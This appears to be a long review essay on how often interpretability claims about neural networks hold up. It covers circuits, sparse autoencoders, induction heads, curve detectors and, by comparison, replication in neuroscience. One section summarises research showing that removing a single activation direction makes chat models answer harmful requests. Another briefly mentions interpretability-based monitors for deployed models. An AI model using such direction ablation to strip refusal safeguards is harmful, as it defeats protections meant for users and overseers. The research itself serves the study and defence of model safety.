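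1. Use a map to translate the network's activations into new coordinates, and reserve some of these for the variable.
2. Replace the reserved coordinates with their values from another sentence.
3. Translate everything back and let the network finish.
4. Check whether it gives the name that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which in this method amount to rotating or reflecting the activations. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm can match any network that solves the task if any reversible map is allowed. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A sufficiently complicated map can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the two sentences from their activations and supplies whatever activations will make the network give the algorithm's answer.

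Such maps can also be learned in practice. A nonlinear map matched the algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the most complicated map scored nearly 100% throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The scores of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

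The choice of map can also change a localisation claim. In a small network that compared pairs of objects, linear maps worked much better in the first layer than in the third, which suggested that the relevant variables were easiest to find in the early layers. The difference disappeared with nonlinear maps.

None of this refutes studies that used linear maps, but their conclusions depend on the assumption that the network stores the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be, a difficulty Hewitt and Liang also faced with probes. Testing on new material helps. The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, apparently because it had memorised facts about particular names instead of finding a variable that the model uses for all of them.

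### Overlap that came from the order of a list

Circuits in larger models are too numerous to list, so researchers usually extract two and measure how much they overlap. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show that this can go badly wrong. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to choose the next step in short logical proofs, then compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were fixed at zero. To see whether the two models used the same attention heads, they took the ten highest-scoring heads from each circuit and divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one.

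Most of the 0.666 overlap, which looks like good evidence of a shared mechanism, came from how the software broke ties. Many heads had the same score, and the software took whichever came first in its numbering. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028.

Suppose, for example, that two models each have two high-scoring heads, a different pair in each, and that the same hundred heads tie for third place in both. If we fill each top-ten list by taking the tied heads in numerical order, both lists get the same eight, so they share 8 of 12 distinct heads, an overlap of 0.67. If we instead choose eight of the tied heads at random for each list, the overlap averages about 0.03.

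Overlap between groups of connections was also low, at 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a random baseline. Even repeated extractions from one model overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, barely more than random selections of the same size (0.75 to 0.77).

A clearer result came from ablating components that appeared in the circuits for proofs that combine several rules but not in the circuits for the individual rules. In the model with few weights, this lowered accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report how they break ties and how much overlap to expect by chance.

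### Different circuits with a shared core

Sheng and Fu compared two models, which might really work differently. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) compared circuits within the same model. The model had to copy from earlier in the prompt, so that after "A B C D ... A B C" it should predict "D". They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a mixture of all four. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

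| Model | Overlap of circuits from the same band | Overlap of circuits from different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In Pythia-1.4b, a circuit extracted for copying rare words and one for copying common words shared little more than a third of their connections, but two circuits for the same kind of word differed almost as much. Someone who extracted only one circuit of each kind would not see this variation and might conclude that the model copies rare words differently from common ones.

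The researchers then tested whether the differences mattered. They added the connections that appeared in only one band's circuits to those found in every condition. This improved copying in the other bands 81 to 97% as much as in the band the connections came from. They also swapped internal activations between bands and found them interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the pattern "phantom specialization". As a check, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and their method correctly detected that the mechanisms differed.

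Overdetermination would explain these results. If several connections can carry the same signal, an algorithm that removes every redundant connection has to keep one of them, and a small change in the data can change which one it keeps.

The size of the shared core depends on how one defines it. In the models above 70 million parameters, connections found in most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. In Pythia-1.4b, connections found in all five conditions recovered only 13.7%, so requiring perfect agreement would have discarded most of the working mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest extracting a circuit several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

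The results also depend on how researchers test a circuit. Many studies, including the one by Wang and colleagues, test whole components and so keep connections that the circuit leaves out. This raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and made the differences between circuits hard to see. The study did not look for specialisation at particular word positions or inside components, and a smaller study of subject-verb agreement included only some of the tests.

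### Dictionaries that change with size

Researchers also have to choose which parts to use when they describe a circuit. Some hoped that sparse autoencoders would settle this by finding a network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that this would require a unique and complete list of features, none of which could be divided into simpler ones.

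They tested completeness by moving features between dictionaries of different sizes trained on GPT-2 small. If adding a feature from a larger dictionary improved a smaller one's reconstruction of the activations, the smaller one had lacked some information. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller dictionary already contained that information and the added feature duplicated it. Some features improved the reconstruction and others worsened it, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, and the larger ones partly described the same information in different units.

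Larger dictionaries can combine features as well as split them. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features and represent a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, and use only "blue square". The training penalty favours the combined features, as it does in feature absorption, even though they add no new information about colours or shapes. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first to separate such combinations. A feature for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task.

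### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

Dictionaries of the same size differ too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed, which sets the random numbers used to start training. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds in dictionaries of 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B. Autoencoders with the standard penalty learned more consistent features across seeds than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of features active.

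*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next word, while each unstable feature has little effect by itself. But the unstable features are not all noise, since they tend to lie in the same regions of activation space from one seed to the next. Similarly, two surveyors could describe every point on the same map using different axes, one with north and east and the other with north-east and north-west, and neither pair would be the true one. A claim about a region of activation space can therefore hold even when a claim about one feature in it is only one of several that fit equally well.

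### Neurons instead of features

Researchers adopted these dictionaries because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret and too many of them seemed to take part in each behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues dispute the second reason in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). Earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP layers, where the neurons' activations are already mixed together. When Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves, circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B became about 100 times smaller. With a better method of scoring the neurons, a circuit of about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly and was as small as one built from autoencoder features.

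Arora and colleagues also repeated a well-known Anthropic study, which had used a method related to the sparse autoencoder to trace how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. That study found an intermediate step for Texas. Arora and colleagues looked at neurons in a different model and found groups for Dallas, Texas and "say a capital", among others. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capitals of other states.

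The researchers chose the 23 neurons in these groups by hand from 257 candidates, partly because their descriptions looked meaningful, so the diagram does not show the whole circuit. Still, the step through Texas has now appeared in two models and two kinds of unit, which supports the step much more strongly than it supports either list of units.

### One refusal direction or several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied how chat models refuse harmful requests. They subtracted a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. Removing the resulting direction from the activations made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This worked in 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters.

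In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead trained directions to have these effects. They found several that worked, including cones of directions, any combination of which could control refusal.

The 2024 title could mean that one direction is enough to switch refusal on and off, which has held up, or that no other direction will do, which the later study contradicts. The directions are not simply backups for each other, like the gates in the box. If they were, the model could still have refused after one was removed. They might instead affect different steps that refusal depends on, or overlap in what they change later in the model. Some may also work through routes that the model seldom uses, as with the trained patches in GPT-2.

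### Changes of course at the laboratories

Google DeepMind's interpretability team asked whether autoencoders are useful, whatever the status of their features. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear probes on the activations did very well, even on kinds of request absent from their training data. Probes that used autoencoder features did worse, especially on the new kinds. The team decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority.

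In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defended autoencoders as a tool for discovery. Unlike a probe, an autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody had thought to label. Non-uniqueness matters less for this purpose, because researchers can test each suggestion separately. It still affects coverage, because an autoencoder trained with another seed might have suggested different concepts.

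Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team would concentrate on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The team was having more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already used tools that do this in monitors for its deployed models, though the tools were not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

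Both decisions count against the hope that a full list of a model's features and circuits would be easy to produce, but neither shows that a particular published claim was false. DeepMind's result compares two tools on one kind of task, and Anthropic's decision is a judgement about what the team can achieve soon.

### If an explanation only has to work

Pragmatists about explanation reply that an explanation is good if it lets people predict and control the network, even if another does so equally well. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and point to a similar case in physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

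The comparison works only for explanations that agree on every case. The AND and OR descriptions of the box agreed on the first two tests but would have disagreed on the third. Explanations of a language model nearly always rest on a small sample of possible inputs, so two that fit equally well so far may make different predictions about a new kind of prompt. Pragmatists therefore have their own reason to look for rival explanations and for inputs on which those explanations disagree.

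How much someone needs to know to control a system also depends on their goal. Knowing about one gate is enough to light the lamp, but making sure it stays dark requires knowing about both. Similarly, an engineer who wants a model to refuse more often can use any direction that works, but removing a dangerous ability requires finding every pathway that can produce it.

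## Claims that held, and the evidence behind them

Some claims about networks and brains have survived years of further testing, though researchers have usually had to refine them. The best example in language models is the induction head, an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in the text. *Case Studies* rates the evidence for it as stronger than that for any other mechanism in a real language model.

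### How an induction head works

Suppose a text mentions "Vera Molnar" and later says "Vera" again, and each name is one token. Two heads together predict "Molnar":

1. At "Molnar", a head in an early layer attends to the position just before it and adds to the residual stream the information that the preceding word was "Vera".
2. At the second "Vera", the induction head, in a later layer, looks for a position where the preceding word was "Vera". It finds "Molnar".
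3. The induction head copies "Molnar" to the output, which raises that word's probability.

The mechanism needs two layers because "Molnar" and the second "Vera" share no information at first, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. It works for any pair of words, even random ones that never appeared together in training.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses repeated random sequences to identify induction heads. An attention head qualifies if, when a token repeats, it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and makes the model more likely to predict that token next.

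### The evidence for induction heads

Researchers at Anthropic could work out the mechanism directly from the weights of small models that have attention layers but no MLP layers. They multiplied a head's matrices together to calculate how attending to any token changes the score of every possible next token. In an induction head, attending to a token mostly raises the score of that same token, so the head tends to copy it. They used another product of matrices to show that the head compares the current token with the token before each earlier position.

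Olsson and colleagues then followed 34 models through training. They measured in-context learning, or how much a model's predictions improve as it reads more of a text, as the average loss at the 50th token minus the average loss at the 500th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. The difference was below 0.15 early in training and jumped to about 0.4 after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about e^0.4 ≈ 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same short period. In one-layer models, which can't form induction heads, in-context learning never improved much.

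The timing could be a coincidence, or both changes could result from something else, such as the model learning to combine layers in general. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture. An attention head finds positions by comparing the current token with a "key" at each earlier position. They let every head mix the key at position j with the key just before it:

new key(j) = s × key(j) + (1 − s) × key(j − 1)

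where training sets s between 0 and 1. Each position then carries information about the preceding word without any help from an earlier head, so a single layer should be enough for induction. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and models with more layers developed it earlier than usual.

They also ablated heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times in all. In the small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. They did not ablate heads in their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters.

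### What causal scrubbing added

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a stricter test of such explanations. An explanation implies that some activations could be replaced with those from a different text without affecting the model's behaviour. For example, if an induction head uses only the preceding word to choose where to attend, researchers can take the activations it uses for that choice from any other text with the same preceding word. They make all the replacements the explanation allows and check whether the model still behaves as before.

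The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applied this to a two-layer attention-only model, starting with an explanation much like the three steps above. According to a reader's notes, *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, the first explanation recovered only 35% of the model's performance. A revised explanation recovered 86%, partly because it let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

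Matching several tokens helps when a word has appeared in more than one phrase. If a text contains "moved to New York" and "born in New Jersey", a head that matches only "New" could predict either "York" or "Jersey" after "born in New". A head that also matches "born in" can select "Jersey". Olsson and colleagues had already allowed for this by defining induction heads as matching "current and/or recent tokens", so the test refined the mechanism without overturning it. The test did not examine how much in-context learning the heads account for.

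The details also differ between models. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second method, in which an early head finds the previous occurrence of the current word and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. Both methods copy the same word, so a claim about what induction heads do applies to more models than a claim about how they do it.

### Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

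Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They called their evidence for this correlational. Some of it was examples, such as a head that copied random sequences and could also match words across English, French and German.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested the proposal on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They studied few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. For example, given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", it should answer "slow". Other researchers had found heads, called function vector heads, that seem to carry a summary of the task. To identify them, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over ordinary prompts for a task, then inserted that average while the model processed a prompt with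 shuffled answers. They scored each head by how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

Some heads scored highly on both induction and function vectors, so ablating the top induction heads could make induction look more important than it was. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating the function vector heads reduced it much more.

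The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. In models with at least 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens more than ablating function vector heads did. Olsson and colleagues would expect this, though the gap shrank in larger models. In the smallest model, ablating either kind of head had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy. These results narrow the claim about in-context learning. Induction heads help models use repeated text, but they are not the main mechanism for learning tasks from examples in larger models.

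Induction heads may still be important during training. Many function vector heads began as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning the simpler induction mechanism helps models learn the more complex function vector mechanism. The researchers had not yet tested this by preventing induction heads from forming.

### Curve detectors

Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied ten neurons in InceptionV1, an image recognition network from Google, that appeared to respond to curves. Each responded most strongly to curves at a different orientation. When the researchers rotated an artificial curve, one neuron's activity fell as the next one's rose. They also looked at photographs from the whole range of a neuron's activity, not just those that activated it most, which guards against the kind of mislabelling that affected neurons in BERT.

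The team worked out from the weights how the neurons detect curves. Neurons in earlier layers detect short lines at various angles. A curve detector adds up signals from lines that fit its preferred curve, with a different angle at each position, and is inhibited by lines at conflicting angles. In 2021 the team used this explanation to write the weights for curve detectors by hand, without copying them from the trained network. The handwritten detectors responded to curves much as the originals did.

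The team also reported curve detectors in other image networks, including AlexNet and VGG19. The claim has held, but the list of ten neurons was incomplete. In 2024 Liv Gorton used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve detectors in InceptionV1, some for orientations that the ten neurons covered poorly. These had been hard to see because none had a dedicated neuron.

### H.M. and the hippocampus

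In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy. Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until his death in 2008, could still hold a conversation and briefly remember a number, but he could not form lasting memories of new events. In 1957 Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner compared him with other patients and found memory loss only in those whose surgery had reached the hippocampus.

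Milner soon found a limit to the claim. H.M. practised tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, and he improved from day to day without remembering the earlier sessions. The hippocampus is therefore necessary for remembering events and facts, but people can learn some skills without it.

H.M.'s surgery had also removed the amygdala and some neighbouring cortex, so researchers could not tell from his case alone which damage had impaired his memory. Another patient, R.B., had significant memory loss after a lack of blood flow killed cells in one part of the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. Experiments on monkeys at first suggested that severe memory loss required damage to both the hippocampus and the amygdala. Later experiments traced the amygdala's apparent role to nearby cortex that surgeons had damaged while reaching it.

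In 2012 researchers tested the claim in the other direction. They labelled the cells in a mouse's hippocampus that were active while it learned to fear one chamber, then moved the mouse to a different chamber and activated the same cells with light. The mouse froze, as if it remembered the danger. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether people need the hippocampus to recall old events, and about how much it contributes to learning facts. Some children with early damage to the hippocampus forget what they did that day but learn enough facts to attend ordinary schools.

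### Orientation tuning

Hubel and Wiesel reported in 1959 that many cells in a cat's primary visual cortex respond best to a bar or edge at a particular angle. Researchers have since found such cells in many mammals, including monkeys and mice, using both electrodes and imaging. In cats and monkeys, neighbouring cells prefer similar angles, whereas in mice, cells with different preferences are mixed together, so the tuning of single cells is common to more species than their layout is.

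Hubel and Wiesel also proposed an explanation for why some cortical cells respond most to bars at a particular orientation. Cells in the thalamus, which passes signals from the eyes to the cortex, respond to small spots. If a cortical cell adds input from several thalamic cells whose spots lie in a row, a bar along that row will activate it most. In 1996 David Ferster and colleagues cooled a cat's visual cortex to silence most of its activity, which left mainly the thalamic input. That input was still tuned to orientation, as the explanation predicts.

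Simple addition of inputs does not fully explain why a cell responds selectively to bars at certain angles. Suppose a cell fires when its input exceeds 8, and a faint bar produces an input of 10 at the best angle and 6 at 30 degrees away. The cell fires only at the best angle. Doubling the contrast raises the inputs to 20 and 12, so the cell should now fire at both angles. Real cells stay about equally selective, and researchers have added inhibition or variability in the input to the explanation. The original observation also covers only part of what the primary visual cortex does. Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated in 2005 that neuroscientists understood 10 to 20% of how it operates under normal conditions.

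### Reading the weights

These claims describe fairly narrow functions, and several methods with different weaknesses support each one. Later corrections mostly concerned how much a part contributes or exactly how it works. But a list of only the claims that held can't show which methods are reliable, because the same methods may also have supported claims that failed.

The result of reading a network's weights does not depend on a choice of test sentences, which protected the account of induction heads in small attention-only models. But reading weights did not settle how a network combines shuffles of five cards, because two teams examined the same weights and described different algorithms. *Case Studies* gives its highest grade to the explanation of modular addition because that explanation covers every weight matrix. The grade seems generous now that researchers disagree about where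 in the network the addition happens. Models with MLP layers are even harder to explain this way, and Olsson and colleagues could not read the full mechanism of induction heads from those models' weights.

### Predicting an untried intervention

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, argue that AI researchers describe trained models in detail but rarely predict anything about them beforehand. They contrast this with Charles Darwin, who saw an orchid with a nectar tube nearly 30 cm long and predicted that a moth with an equally long tongue existed. Naturalists found the moth four decades later.

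The experiment with mixed keys tested a prediction of this kind. If one-layer models had failed at in-context learning only because they were small, changing the keys should not have helped. Predicting that a ROME edit would change a fact was a weaker test, because edits also worked in layers where tracing had found little effect.

Testing a prediction can also cast doubt on a proposed mechanism. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested whether language models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The carry is 1 in 17 + 25, because the units add up to 12, and 0 in 30 + 47. If a model stores the carry separately, patching it from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The researchers used distributed alignment search to look for activations that behaved this way. Even in the best layer, patching produced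 the predicted answer only 65% of the time in Llama-3.1 8B and 35% in Gemma-2 2B. The models may add in some other way, or the search may have missed the carry.

### Rebuilding the mechanism

The handmade curve detectors showed that the proposed arrangement of weights is enough to detect curves, which ablation alone cannot establish. But a reconstruction can work even if the original works differently. Wu and colleagues built idealised networks from the coset account. These networks combined shuffles correctly but did not match the real networks closely enough for a compact proof to guarantee any accuracy.

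In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) propose rebuilding a network one step at a time. Researchers check whether each step of the explanation matches the corresponding part of the network, and whether the network still gives the same answer with that part replaced. They then repeat both checks with all the steps up to that point combined, because small errors can add up. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). In the worst case, where no two errors occur together, this falls to 50%.

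According to Palumbo and colleagues, the original study of modular addition tested the steps of its explanation separately but not in combination. They ran the combined tests, and the explanation passed. They also applied the method to a small transformer that determines whether a logical formula with five variables can be true. The transformer appears to read the formula's clauses and then test possible combinations of true and false values for the variables, of which there are only 2⁵ = 32.

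### Testing more models and seeds

Biderman and colleagues point out that most studies of circuits examine a single model, often at a single point in training. Finding curve detectors in several image networks made it unlikely that they were a quirk of InceptionV1. Similarly, finding orientation tuning in many species showed that it does not depend on how a cat's cortex is organised.

Repeating a study on more models does not help if every repetition has the same flaw. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads and in-context learning appearing together in model after model, but they could not tell from this correlation whether the heads also caused few-shot learning. They also trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary with the random seed. Seeds matter a lot for some claims, such as those about individual features in a sparse autoencoder.

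### Following a mechanism through training

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. For one task, the name task from the indirect object circuit, they worked out the algorithm the model used at the end of training, then measured how strongly it relied on each step at earlier points.

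The algorithm stayed much the same once it had formed, but the heads changed. In Pythia-160m, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one after 30 billion. On another task, completing a range of years, the main head for finding the next item in a sequence stopped doing so late in training, just as a head in the last layer started. The model's performance on both tasks remained stable. A claim that a Pythia model uses name movers would therefore have stayed true even after a claim about one particular head had become false.

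The algorithm was also similar in the larger Pythia models that learned the task, with some differences. Pythia-160m did not use duplicate token heads, though the larger models did. Copy suppression heads helped in Pythia by lowering the probability of the repeated, wrong name, whereas in GPT-2 small they lowered the probability of the right name. Tigges and colleagues studied only simple tasks in one family of models, so algorithms may vary more on harder tasks.

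*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces induction heads to the training examples that promote them, also found that when some induction heads in Pythia-160m weakened, others compensated by strengthening. In the much smaller Pythia-14m, the heads mostly changed in the same direction.

Tracking a model through training helps protect a claim from being overturned only if researchers measure the right thing. In the Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise with the induction heads and kept rising as the function vector heads grew stronger. The measure that Olsson and colleagues used levelled off after the first jump, so it did not show that a second mechanism was developing.

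### Recovering planted mechanisms

Researchers can also test their methods on networks whose mechanism they already know. A compiler called Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. These weights don't resemble those of trained networks, so *InterpBench* (2024) trains networks to follow Tracr's circuits, which produces more realistic weights. The collection has 85 such networks, plus one with a simplified circuit for identifying indirect objects.

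Planted circuits can show whether a test recognises a correct answer, as Shi and colleagues' strict statistical tests did with two handmade circuits.

Mueller and colleagues trained a network to contain a known indirect object circuit and tested how well various methods ranked the network's connections. The recovery score in the table is the probability that a method ranks a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it, so guessing should score about 0.5. The other column shows how far each method's circuits in GPT-2 small were from perfect faithfulness, averaged over many circuit sizes.

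| Method | Distance from perfect faithfulness in GPT-2 (lower is better) | Recovery of the planted circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| EAP-IG, varying activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| EAP-IG, varying inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| A simpler estimate, with average values inserted | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Exact patching found the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 but did worse than guessing on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have done poorly because it is slow, and so was run on fewer examples, and because it tests connections one at a time when several may matter together. Random scores missed the expected 0.5 by 0.06, so small differences in the last column mean little. The two columns also come from different networks. Even so, a method's success at finding faithful circuits is not enough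 to show that it finds the right connections.

Newer methods have not settled the question. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight entries from three teams, and several entries improved on the best earlier faithfulness scores. Combining the scores of several methods helped, as did discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples. But the paper gives no scores for the new methods on the planted circuit.

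In October 2026 Geng and colleagues used ten InterpBench networks to test the faithfulness score. The known circuits gave the same answers as the full networks at least 97% of the time. In one network, when the researchers set everything outside the circuit to zero, an altered circuit scored higher than the known one in 72% of comparisons. In those cases the altered circuit matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the known one did. When the researchers used values from other prompts instead of zeros, the altered circuit scored higher in 1% of comparisons. Without a known circuit, researchers could easily have taken the higher score as evidence for the wrong circuit.

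## How often claims are revised in each field

An overturn rate depends on how many claims a field has made, including those that nobody has gone back to test. Suppose a field has published N claims, and researchers have re-examined m of them and revised r. If every untested claim would hold, the share that needs revising is r/N. If every untested claim would fail, the share is (r + N − m)/N. So

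r/N ≤ true share ≤ (r + N − m)/N

If a field has made 100 claims, and researchers have re-examined 15 and revised 10 of those, they have revised 67% of the claims they re-examined. But the share of all 100 claims that needs revising could be anywhere from 10% to 95%. That range is 85 percentage points wide because nobody has re-examined the other 85 claims, and only more testing can narrow it.

### Why famous claims get more tests

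The 67% isn't a reliable estimate for the whole field because researchers didn't pick the 15 claims at random. They mostly revisit famous claims, because more people want to build on them and papers that contradict them are easier to publish. Bold claims also become famous more easily than modest ones, and they can fail in more ways.

Suppose 20 of the 100 claims are bold and 80 are modest, and that half of the bold claims and a tenth of the modest ones are wrong. Then 18% of all the claims are wrong. If researchers re-examine ten bold claims and ten modest ones, they should find about six wrong out of 20, or 30%.

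The bias can also go the other way. Researchers often repeat a result because they trust it and need it for their own work, and they may not publish a quick attempt that fails. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out that much of what interpretability researchers learn from repeating each other's work stays in forum posts, chat servers and private messages. They propose a public platform for collecting such results, because the field has no shared system for auditing experiments. Until such a platform exists, nobody can count m or r properly.

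Re-testing a random sample of claims would avoid most of these problems, but none of the studies below did this. If researchers re-tested 50 randomly chosen claims and half failed, the 95% confidence interval for the field's failure rate would be roughly 36% to 64%.

### Brain structure and behaviour

Neuroscientists have measured how often some kinds of result recur. *A purely confirmatory replication study of structural brain-behavior correlations* (Boekel, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2015) repeated five studies that had linked brain structure to behaviour. One had reported that people with more Facebook friends have more grey matter in the amygdala and several other regions. The team tested 17 correlations in up to 36 students whose brains their laboratory had already scanned. They published their methods before looking at the data, and used maps of the relevant regions sent by the original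 researchers.

The team calculated a Bayes factor for each correlation, comparing no correlation with a correlation in the predicted direction. The data favoured no correlation in 16 of the 17 cases, but the evidence was moderate or strong in only eight. In one of the weaker cases, the correlation was −0.18, in the predicted direction, and the Bayes factor favouring no correlation was only 1.71. The failure rate is 94% by the team's criterion, which counted any evidence for no correlation as a failure, and 47% if only moderate or strong evidence counts.

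The sample of 36 people was small. If the true correlation is 0.3, a one-sided test at the 5% level will detect it in only about 55% of samples that size. Boekel and colleagues answer that a small sample can still be informative, as it was in the eight clearer cases, but they also call for larger replications. The team did not choose the five studies at random. They chose studies with short behavioural tests, and dropped four of the nine they had planned to repeat, three because of problems with the maps of brain regions and one because the students' political views were too similar to correlate with anything.

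Muhlert and Ridgway commented on the study in *Failed replications, contributing factors and careful interpretations* (2016). The study's own team later found that their scanner's software had added an averaged image to the end of some data files, and that they had analysed it as a real measurement. In a corrigendum (2017), they recalculated five of the 17 correlations and reached the same conclusions. The study's page in FORRT's online database of replications lists no attempt to repeat it, though FORRT warns that a missing record is not evidence of failure.

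Later studies with other data support the general result. Kharabian Masouleh, Eickhoff and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical examination of the replicability of associations*, compared a wide range of psychological measures with grey matter volume in healthy adults. Significant associations were rare, and those found in an open-ended search seldom replicated. *Empirical facts from search for replicable associations* (2022) found the same for cortical thickness in a different dataset, and replication was even less common in smaller samples. The researchers used the association between brain structure and age to check that their methods could find a real effect.

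Some associations do replicate. *A cross-cohort replicable and heritable latent dimension* (2022) describes a whole-brain pattern associated with better cognitive control and more positive mood in two large groups of people. Wang, McPherson and colleagues (2026) report that the replicability of such broad patterns depends on people's clinical profile.

All of these results concern differences between people. If the correlation with Facebook friends is false, we learn nothing about what the amygdala does, so even a 94% failure rate among these results would not show how often claims about mechanisms fail.

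### Small samples and many analysts

A study's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect that really exists. *Power failure* (Button, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2013) estimated it for neuroscience. According to Replication Index's *Power Failure in Neuroscience* (2014), Button and colleagues took 49 meta-analyses from 2011, which combined 730 studies. They used each meta-analysis's estimate of the effect to calculate the power of each study in it. The median power was 21%.

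Low statistical power makes positive results less trustworthy. Suppose researchers test 1,000 possible effects, of which 200 are real, and accept a 5% false positive rate.

| Power | Real effects detected | False positives | Share of positive results that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 42 | 40 | 51% |
| 80% | 160 | 40 | 80% |

The 51% depends on my assumption that one tested effect in five is real, and nobody knows the true proportion. Button and colleagues measured power but did not check which of the 730 studies were right. In 2017 Camilla Nord and colleagues reanalysed the same studies and found that power varied greatly between areas of research, so the median describes many of them poorly.

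Marek and colleagues (2022) looked at how large the correlations between brains and behaviour really are, using scans of about 50,000 people. The median correlation was 0.01, and the largest that replicated was 0.16. The typical study of this kind had about 25 participants. In a sample that small, a correlation has to be at least 0.40 to be statistically significant, which is more than twice the largest one that replicated. To detect a correlation of 0.06 with 80% power, researchers need about

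(1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.06² ≈ 2,200 people

This explains why so many of these correlations disappear when researchers test them again. It does not apply to a study that compares one person's responses to faces and to objects, where the effects can be far larger.

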